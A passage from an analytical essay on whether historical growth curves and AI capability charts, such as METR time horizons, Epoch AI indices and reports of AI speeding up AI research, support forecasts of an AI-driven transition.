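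Write A for technology and N for population. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × N^α, where α is less than 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Output per head stays constant only if N grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A. If A grows at the rate gN, then

growth rate of N = [g / (1 − α)] × N

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the population grows hyperbolically. When α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people.

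Kremer compared this with population estimates going back a million years. The fit was good until recent times, when rising incomes stopped leading to larger families. Kremer therefore extended the model so that population growth eventually falls as people become richer. The early estimates are the same doubtful ones everyone uses, so a second test, which doesn't require a long series, provides more interesting evidence.

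At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reached the others. The order in 1500 was as expected. Europe, Asia and Africa had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania lacked some of mainland Australia's tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five cases are very few, and a large region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. But nobody selected these places to produce a straight line on a graph, and the comparison supports the link between population and invention even if the population figures for 10,000 BC are badly wrong.

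Open Philanthropy's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* says that for most of history, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep produced more people, with little lasting improvement in living standards. In the last century or so, it says, the pattern "flipped", and women had fewer children while incomes rose. Since then, population has not been a good measure of technology, and a slowdown in one doesn't prove a slowdown in the other.

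### Exponential steps that look like a hyperbola

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits De Long's output estimates with three periods of exponential growth instead of a hyperbola. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth in each later period was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before, and output multiplied by a few hundred during each of the first two.

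On a log-log chart, such a series can look much like a smooth hyperbola. Suppose an economy doubles eight times in each mode, with doubling times of 100,000 years, then 1,000, then 10, and so on. The first three modes last 800,000, 8,000 and 80 years. If the series continues, infinitely many modes fit into about 808,000 years, so the series has an end date from which to count back.

| Start of mode | Years until the end date | Output |
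|---|---|---|
| First | 808,081 | 1 |
| Second | 8,081 | 256 |
| Third | 81 | 65,536 |
| Fourth | 0.81 | 16.8 million |

From each row to the next, the time left falls 100-fold and output rises 256-fold, so the four points lie exactly on a straight line on log-log axes. Within each mode the curve bulges above the line by a factor of up to 13, which is only about 15 per cent of the height of a chart that covers 24 doublings. If there were only a few rough estimates for each mode, the bulges would be hard to tell from errors in the data.

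The two descriptions differ on what happened between the jumps. If growth was hyperbolic, it sped up throughout the farming era, and the Industrial Revolution was the steep part of a curve that began long before. In Hanson's account, farming societies grew at a constant rate for thousands of years until a new, faster kind of growth began. To decide between them, we need to know whether the growth rate rose between about 5000 BC and 1700, a period for which the data are poor.

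In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the population figures for most of this period are too close to guesswork to show a smooth rise in the growth rate, and that the apparent fit depends heavily on the jump at the Industrial Revolution. A few separate transitions would explain the reliable part of the record about as well as a smooth acceleration would.

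The Census Bureau's range of population estimates for the year 1 is so wide that growth could have sped up or slowed down afterwards. If there were 170 million people in the year 1, the population grew by 0.03 to 0.05 per cent a year over the previous ten thousand years, and then by 0.07 per cent a year to reach Yakovenko's figure of 580 million in 1693. If there were 400 million, it grew by 0.04 to 0.06 per cent a year before the year 1 and by 0.02 per cent a year afterwards. Averages over such long periods also conceal plagues, famines and recoveries.

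Hanson's version depends on the same estimates, and it has also matched growth since 2000 poorly. His fit treated industry as still taking over from farming, so it implied that growth would rise further, towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, or nearly 12 per cent a year. World output took 19 years to double after 2000.

### World output and the year 2047

The economist David Roodman added chance to the curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts with an equation in which the growth rate of world output y depends on output itself:

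growth rate = s × y^B

If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is greater than 0, the growth rate rises as the economy grows, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman adds a random shock at every moment and a term for gains and losses from outside the system, such as depreciation. History is then one of many paths that the same rules could have produced, including some in which an epidemic or a change in climate delays the wheel by a thousand years.

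With data from 10,000 BC, Roodman's preferred value of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent. Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a chance of about one in 10⁶⁹ that an explosion never comes. The date is uncertain even within the model. The median is 2047, and half of the model's possible futures reach growth of 30 per cent a year by 2043. These probabilities account only for random shocks and assume that the equation is right.

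Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicts from the preceding ones. This fit may be too close, because only a fifth of the observations should fall in that range if the model has the right amount of randomness. One possible reason is that the early figures are smoother than real history, because compilers often fill the gap between two estimates with steady growth.

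The date also depends heavily on the method. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world output from the year 1 to 1973 with a hyperbola whose denominator is squared, and gets an "economic doomsday" on 23 July 2005. The trend ended at about the same time as the data in that fit. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, world output grew by nearly 5 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, faster than in any earlier period, and it has grown more slowly since. On a simple hyperbola with Roodman's exponent and an end date of 2047, growth should have been about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, whereas the doubling of output since 2000 implies an average of 3.7 per cent a year.

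Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output and says the projection "collides with the laws of physics". He thinks the steady growth of recent times is the greater puzzle. Income per head in the United States has risen by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Economists usually build steady growth into their models by assuming it, for instance with a fixed rate of technical progress. In models where technology, population and capital all depend on one another, steady growth essentially never happens. Population growth doesn't seem to explain the steadiness, because it fell in the United States from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s while income per head kept rising at much the same pace.

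This is a good argument against treating 2 or 3 per cent a year as a law of nature, but a less convincing reason to expect an explosion. Growth at the frontier didn't accelerate during the two centuries for which there is good data, and the evidence for acceleration before that is poor. Roodman also notes that an explosion can turn into a collapse when natural resources are part of the system, and concludes that the economy is less stable than it looks and that the range of possible futures is wide. Some expect AI to restart the acceleration by doing the inventing that once required more people.

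### Energy, from galaxies to cities

World energy use followed a similar course. The historian Vaclav Smil estimates that it roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and grew about tenfold in the twentieth. It grew by an average of about 4 per cent a year between 1950 and 1970 and about 2 per cent a year over the following half-century.

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson extends the comparison to the whole universe, with a quantity that can in principle be measured for anything. Energy rate density is the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. For the human body, about 130 watts and 65 kilograms give 2 watts per kilogram. The Sun is enormously brighter than a person, but it is also so heavy that each kilogram produces only 0.0002 watts. Chaisson's 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution* gives these values, converted here to watts per kilogram:

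| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Earth's atmosphere and upper ocean | 0.0075 |
| Plants | 0.09 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Modern society | 50 |

Chaisson plots each value at the time that kind of system first appeared. The values rise a millionfold, slowly for billions of years and then ever more steeply. Chaisson takes them as a measure of growing complexity. Unlike Modis's complexity, they don't depend on the gaps between dates, so a steep rise towards the present isn't built into the definition.

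The systems, however, can be chosen as freely as the milestones. A mouse uses several times as much energy per kilogram as a person, and a candle flame uses far more than either. On a list that went from stars to bacteria to mice to people, energy use per kilogram would fall at the last step. Like the milestone lists, the sequence from galaxies to brains to cities follows the line that leads to us.

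The order of Chaisson's list also depends on what he counts as part of each system, though there are reasons for his choices. He divides the sunlight that the Earth absorbs by the mass of the atmosphere and the upper ocean, where it drives the weather. Dividing by the mass of the whole planet instead gives about 0.00000002 watts per kilogram, far below the figure for the Milky Way. For society, he divides all the energy that people and their machines use by the mass of human bodies alone. Including the roughly one trillion tonnes of buildings, roads and machines would lower society's figure to about 0.02 watts per kilogram, below that of a plant.

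Comparisons within one kind of system avoid most of these problems. Chaisson's figures for human societies rise from about 4 watts per kilogram of human body for hunter-gatherers to 10 for early farmers, 50 for industrial societies and 200 for the richest countries today. This is real acceleration, because the first step took hundreds of thousands of years and the last two took a few centuries. But energy use per person in the United States peaked in the 1970s and has since fallen by about a fifth.

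### Three centuries of acceleration

The evidence is strongest for about 1700 to the 1960s. The next table shows average annual population growth, based on the same estimates as before, and the growth that the 1960 formula implies.

| Period | Estimated growth per year | Growth by the 1960 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.03–0.06% | 0.02% |
| AD 1 to 1693 | 0.02–0.07% | 0.11% |
| 1693 to 1805 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
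| 1805 to 1926 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1926 to 1974 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 1974 to 2022 | 1.4% | 4.9% |

The rise after 1693 is far larger than any likely error in the figures, and output and energy use rose with it. There is also a good case for one earlier increase. Hunter-gatherer populations can't have grown by even 0.03 per cent a year for long, since at that rate a thousand people would become more than 8 billion in about 53,000 years. Growth must have been much slower before farming, whatever the exact numbers were. Between the spread of farming and about 1700, the figures are consistent with steady growth, gradual acceleration or a slowdown.

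The acceleration stopped at slightly different times for population, output and energy use. The world population growth rate peaked in 1963, and growth in world output and energy use slowed from the early 1970s. All three kept growing, and income per head in the leading economies had been rising at a fairly steady rate for much longer. A slowdown of fifty or sixty years could be a pause, as Roodman allows, but the recent data are much better than the ancient data behind the case for a longer trend.

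These counts therefore support only a small part of the milestone charts. Korotayev treats population and milestones as two signs of one process, but Bellina and colleagues call this a mistake. Even if they are signs of one process, population counts don't cover the billions of years before there were people. On the metre-long logarithmic timeline that counts back from 2026, the years from 1700 to 1963 take up 7 centimetres, and the years since 1963, when growth peaked, take up the last 18.

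## How have these charts been used to predict a transition driven by AI?

The argument from accelerating history to AI has five steps: history has sped up, a single cause has driven the acceleration, that cause is still at work, a great change is therefore near, and AI is the form it will most likely take. Milestone charts bear only on the first step, so the cause, the date and the role of AI have to come from elsewhere.

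### Kurzweil's date of 2045

Kurzweil attributes the acceleration to evolution using the products of each stage to build the next. Biology produced a species that makes tools, and those tools now help to make better ones. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil says the milestone charts show technology growing smoothly out of biology. He thinks a few tens of thousands of bytes of genetic information separate us from our primate ancestors, enough for a bigger skull, a larger cortex and a workable thumb. The next stage begins when people understand their own intelligence well enough to copy it into machines and improve it. This argument implies that AI is the next entry on the chart, but not when it will arrive.

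Kurzweil's date for the transition comes from a calculation in *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumes that reproducing a human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the top of the range from his four estimation methods, so ten billion brains would take 10²⁶. He then forecasts how much computing $1,000 will buy and assumes that the world will spend a billion times that amount, or a trillion dollars, each year.

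| Period | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Calculations per second for $1 trillion | Compared with all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2030s | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | equal |
| Mid-2040s | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ | a billion times as much |

Kurzweil puts the Singularity at the second row because he doesn't think equality alone would change life profoundly enough. On these figures, raising the threshold tenfold delays the date by only about a year and a half.

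The assumed growth rate matters much more. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, and fitting them into about 13 years requires one every five months. Data in Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, show that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every year and a half on average from 1939 to 2023. At that pace, 30 doublings would take 45 years and end in the late 2070s. Kurzweil also allowed for specialised chips that would reach 10²⁰ by the early 2030s, which would bring the date forward to the early 2060s.

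Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by expecting the doubling time for the price-performance of computing to keep shrinking, as he thought it had from three years in 1900 to about one in 2005. On a semi-log chart, this produces a line that bends upwards. Yet he told Kevin Kelly that only a straight line on such a chart may be extended. His date therefore also depends on an acceleration, though in computing rather than in the milestones.

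*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps Kurzweil's earlier dates of 2029 for AI that matches human intelligence and 2045 for the Singularity. Hardware has fallen behind his original schedule. His 2005 book expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020, but by Kurzweil's figures it bought a little over 10¹⁴ in 2023. That is still within his range of estimates for the brain's computing power, which starts at 10¹⁴, so by the lowest estimate the hardware arrived roughly on time.

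Kurzweil was right that software would make great progress by the late 2020s, but it didn't happen the way he expected. In 2006 he expected people to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions "within about twenty years", which would be now. Nobody has done this. Today's most capable AI systems learned mainly from enormous amounts of text, followed by practice on tasks, and detailed models of brain regions contributed little to them.

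### What Big History writers expect

Some writers on Big History do take their date from the milestones. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, puts a decisive turning point around the middle of this century. His cause is a recurring crisis. People's tools become more powerful than their customs can restrain, and a society then either develops better restraint or destroys itself. He writes this as

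internal sustainability = f₁(R) / f₂(T)

where R is the quality of cultural restraint and T is technological power. More technology protects a society from droughts and invaders but leaves it more exposed to its own leaders and public moods.

Nazaretyan sees three possible outcomes. Life on Earth could collapse, until the planet is as dead as the Moon. Civilisation could level off for a long time, though he expects it would eventually fail. Or it could reach a new level and spread its intelligence into the cosmos. He once agreed with the astronomer Martin Rees that humanity had an even chance of surviving the century, but by 2017 he thought this too optimistic, because the decline in violence had reversed since 2011. He thinks the outcome depends mostly on whether people can find meaning in life without an enemy, and AI plays little part in his account.

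Nazaretyan's evidence for a mid-century date is weaker than it looks. He says that Panov, Kurzweil and the economist Graeme Snooks arrived at it independently, but Panov's fit gave 2004, and Kurzweil's 2045 comes from the price of computing. Nazaretyan also argues that the regular spacing of past crises rules out meteorites and volcanoes as the causes of mass extinctions. A list of dates is not nearly enough to show this. The spacing may come from how someone chose the entries, and there is a crater from the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, which is physical evidence of the impact.

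AI has a larger role in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity* by Panov, LePoire and colleagues. They divide cosmic history into two "arms". In the first, matter formed galaxies and stars at a slowing pace, and in the second, life and civilisation developed at an accelerating pace. They think the second arm will end within a few decades at most, and ask what could connect it to a third. They base their answer on the link between the first two. Stars made the heavy elements, but those elements can form planets and living things without the stars. Similarly, AI that surpassed people in every respect could go on evolving without them. If such AI is impossible, or chooses to stay with people, people and machines would form a combined system instead.

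They put all this forward as questions, which seems right, because the curve gives no evidence that computers are involved. The curve doesn't determine the date either. The same introduction describes a fit by Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Korotayev to technological changes over the past 40,000 years. That fit has an R² of 0.99 and puts the singularity in the early twenty-second century, while Korotayev's fit to Modis's list, with a similarly high R², puts it in 2029. In the later forecast, technology speeds up again after the 2030s, partly to meet the needs of ageing populations, and slows towards the end of the century.

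Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, treat the date near 2029 as the point where a long slowdown begins. LePoire explores what that slowdown would be like in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*. The title comes from early nuclear experiments in which physicists pushed two pieces of plutonium as close together as they dared. LePoire thinks society may be doing something similar with the pace of change. He would welcome a slowdown because people would have more time to test new technology and their skills would go out of date less quickly. He cites fundamental physics as a precedent, where discoveries came fastest in the first half of the twentieth century and have since become harder and more expensive. He doubts that AI will take over social decisions and create a utopia, writing that "the trend does not seem to be going that way".

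People who accept much the same hyperbolic curve variously expect a collapse, a takeover by machines or a calmer life. The curve gives no basis for choosing between these outcomes, because it has no values after its end date.

### Karnofsky's long timelines

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2021 blog series *The Most Important Century* that AI could make this century the most important in history. One post puts the galaxy's past and future on a linear timeline billions of years long. If people or their machines ever spread across the galaxy, even 100,000 years from now, the period from the first cities to the start of that expansion is too short to see on the timeline, and we live in it. Karnofsky concludes that we can't reject a forecast just because it makes our own time exceptional. Nearly every forecast does, except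 those in which nobody ever spreads across the galaxy, and he considers that a bold claim too.

Another post applies the idea to economic growth. If the world economy grew 2 per cent a year, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth at the present rate therefore can't last long by cosmic standards. It has to speed up for a while, slow down or collapse.

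Neither post predicts when the change will happen. Karnofsky estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI able to automate science and technology would arrive by 2036, about a half chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He based those figures largely on estimates of how much computing such AI would need and on surveys of experts. The timelines are meant only to answer people who find the conclusion too strange to consider.

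The charts pick out an era fairly well, but not a particular century. Readers in the years 1000 and 5000 would fall within the same sliver of the timeline. The growth argument allows the change to come at any point in 82 centuries, and it is as consistent with growth fading gradually as with an explosion. Karnofsky's case for an explosion relied partly on the long acceleration in world output that Roodman modelled, for which the evidence before about 1700 is poor.

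The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the starting odds of this century being the most influential are very low. If the future is long, there will be a huge number of centuries and only one can be the most influential, so we would need strong evidence to conclude that it is ours. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that early centuries should have higher starting odds, because an early generation can affect all the later ones or prevent them from existing. Ord's point seems right, and it makes Karnofsky's claim easier to believe. But it favours every early century, so the case for this one still depends on evidence about AI.

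### Charts of AI itself

Much of that evidence now comes from charts that begin in the last decade or two. They plot time on a linear axis and capability either on a logarithmic axis or as an index that is already logarithmic.

The best-known example is the work of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures a system's "time horizon". Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. An AI system then tries the same tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to the system's success rate against the human time, and uses the curve to find the length of task at which the system should succeed half the time. This length is the system's 50 per cent time horizon. If the horizon is two hours, the tasks at that level take skilled people about two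 hours, and the AI usually works on them for much less time.

AI time horizons were a few seconds in 2019. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or growth of about 3.6 times a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a faster recent doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

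Forecasters have struggled to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out weeks later with a horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecast "much too conservative". The new figure was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

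In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, gains continued on tasks that a computer can check but were weaker where the work required judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the tests useful.

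The research group Epoch AI tracks both capability and computing power. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For computing power, Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, from October 2026, estimates that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023. On a semi-log chart, the slope of the line has fallen by about half. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...*, from November 2026, estimates that the number of AI agents that could run on all the chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to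 mid-2026.

None of these forecasts needs a list of milestones, so METR's doubling time would be the same even if every milestone chart were an artefact of selection. The choice of zero point does not affect the shape either, because moving the start of a linear time axis does not change the slope. METR also tested whether the horizons followed a hyperbola, the curve of the milestone charts, and found that an exponential fitted much better for models released up to March 2025. It rejected a logistic curve because the data show no slowdown, and until they do, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

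### Steady or explosive?

Epoch AI's index rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's horizons shoot upwards on a linear axis. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, calls them "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". The index comes from the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of a test and α sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model one unit below a test's difficulty scores 27 per cent, and one two units above it scores 88 per cent. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.7. The index is therefore already logarithmic, and adding a fixed number of points does roughly what multiplying the time horizon by a fixed number does.

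A hypothetical series of models shows how much depends on the unit of measurement. Each year, the index rises by 14 points and the time horizon quadruples. The odds of success on a four-hour task equal the time horizon divided by four hours, a simple case of METR's logistic curve.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 hour | 20% |
| 1 | 144 | 4 hours | 50% |
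| 2 | 158 | 16 hours | 80% |
| 3 | 172 | 64 hours | 94% |
| 4 | 186 | 256 hours | 98% |

When the same models are plotted on linear axes, progress is steady in the second column, explosive in the third and nearly over in the fourth. A logarithmic axis would turn the third column into a straight line as well.

There may be no answer to which column shows the real pace. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it. On Cotra's figures, that step added seven hours, while all earlier progress added up to five. The same step was a little over one doubling, after about a dozen since 2019.

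Equal ratios of task length aren't necessarily equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart.

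The slope of METR's trend line is more certain than its height. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Multiplying or dividing every horizon by 2.3 shifts every logarithm by the same amount, so the line on a logarithmic axis moves up or down without changing its slope.

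The gap is much larger when people measure real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data on work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's for the same models. For the best models of early September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data works out at about 12 minutes.

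On a logarithmic chart, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. But that holds only if AI improves as fast at real work as it does on tests, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. If that continues, the gap will keep widening. The comparison uses extrapolated horizons instead of METR's own measurements and contains little or no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Still, it is the most direct evidence so far that a straight line on a benchmark chart may not describe ordinary work.

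These charts have a different selection problem from the milestone lists. Lewis notes that test designers try to choose tasks that separate current models from the next ones. If new tests cover a wider or narrower range of difficulty than the old ones, the index can follow a straight line even as capability speeds up or stalls. Both charts show a faster pace from 2024, which he thinks a shared measurement flaw might explain.

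### When AI speeds up AI research

The AI charts also show a specific, measurable cause, which the milestone charts lack. If AI does research itself, it could restore the feedback loop between population and ideas that weakened when richer families began to have fewer children.

In November 2026, METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the study found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't check much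 of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Cotra estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the rate of progress. Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better methods. If computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, since AI may not account for all of the speed-up. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings her estimate to about 10 times. Staff at Anthropic informally report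 about 12.

If the effect compounds, her simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. This would be hyperbolic growth with a known mechanism, and the argument for it is much better than one based on a line through the Cambrian explosion and the Internet. But a single doubling of the pace is also consistent so far with exponential growth at a new, steeper rate. An explosion would require the pace to keep rising. Li and colleagues showed that a fixed delay before each improvement can speed up research rules out infinite growth, and training and testing a new model takes time. The doubling is also measured on an internal version of Epoch AI's index, so progress is twice as fast only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down.

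*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI begins to automate its own development, therefore received two opposite assessments in the same month. Mowshowitz judged that events were several months ahead of it, while Naam found that its task lengths were more than 100 times too long. Mowshowitz was looking at the pace of progress inside Anthropic, and Naam at the length of jobs that AI completes reliably at OpenAI and Google. Both could be right for now, but not for long if faster research is to transform ordinary work.

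### Is AI the missing milestone?

The original milestone lists end in the 1990s, and AI is the obvious candidate for the next entry. Modis has already added it, dated 2023. The best argument for including it is the spread of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. More than a billion people now use AI, and they use it for many kinds of work, as they do writing, printing and the Internet.

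The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more dramatic candidate. Mathematicians had tried for more than a century and a half to prove this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

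But none of Modis's 28 milestones is a theorem. The nearest entry is the invention of zero and decimals, which billions of people use every day. For this question, the proof probably matters more as evidence of what AI can do than as a milestone. Modis's method would probably merge the release of ChatGPT and the proof anyway, since they are only four years apart.

It is too early to say whether AI ranks with printing or the Industrial Revolution. People both underestimate and overestimate the importance of events in their own time. *The New York Times* reported the invention of the transistor in July 1948 in a few paragraphs of its radio column, on page 46. An example of overestimating is Schmidhuber's 2006 claim that the most important recent event in AI was its transition to a formal science, with theorems about ideal problem-solvers. He asked whether one such theory would count as a milestone,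 though he warned in the same essay that recent events are the hardest to judge. Twenty years later, the systems people use owe far more to trial and error with large neural networks.

AI's importance is even harder to judge from the milestone charts. Modis's formula can't give AI a value until another milestone follows it, and a list-maker who favours recent events would add AI in 2026 whether or not it deserved a place. A better test would be whether people writing in 2100 still include it, and how many later inventions depended on it.

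Schmidhuber's series can be checked sooner, because he described two future entries in advance. He expected that by about 2020 many computers would have much more raw power than a human brain. He estimated that the best supercomputers of 2006 had about 1 per cent of a brain's power, which implies that a brain performs about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In November 2020, eight machines on the public ranking of supercomputers exceeded that. "Many" was therefore an exaggeration by his own measure, although a single high-end AI chip of 2020 would have exceeded Kurzweil's lowest estimate for the brain. Schmidhuber also expected computers to become 1,000 times faster every decade, or about 16,000 times faster from 2006 to 2020, but the fastest supercomputer became about 1,600 times faster.

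For about 2030, Schmidhuber asks whether practical "Gödel machines" will start a runaway evolution of self-improving minds. A Gödel machine is a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help it reach its goal. Nothing like that is in use. AI now writes much of the code for its successors and has become very good at proofs, but companies test new models to decide whether they are better. METR's study found a doubling of the pace, which is far from a runaway, though Schmidhuber's date is still about four years off.
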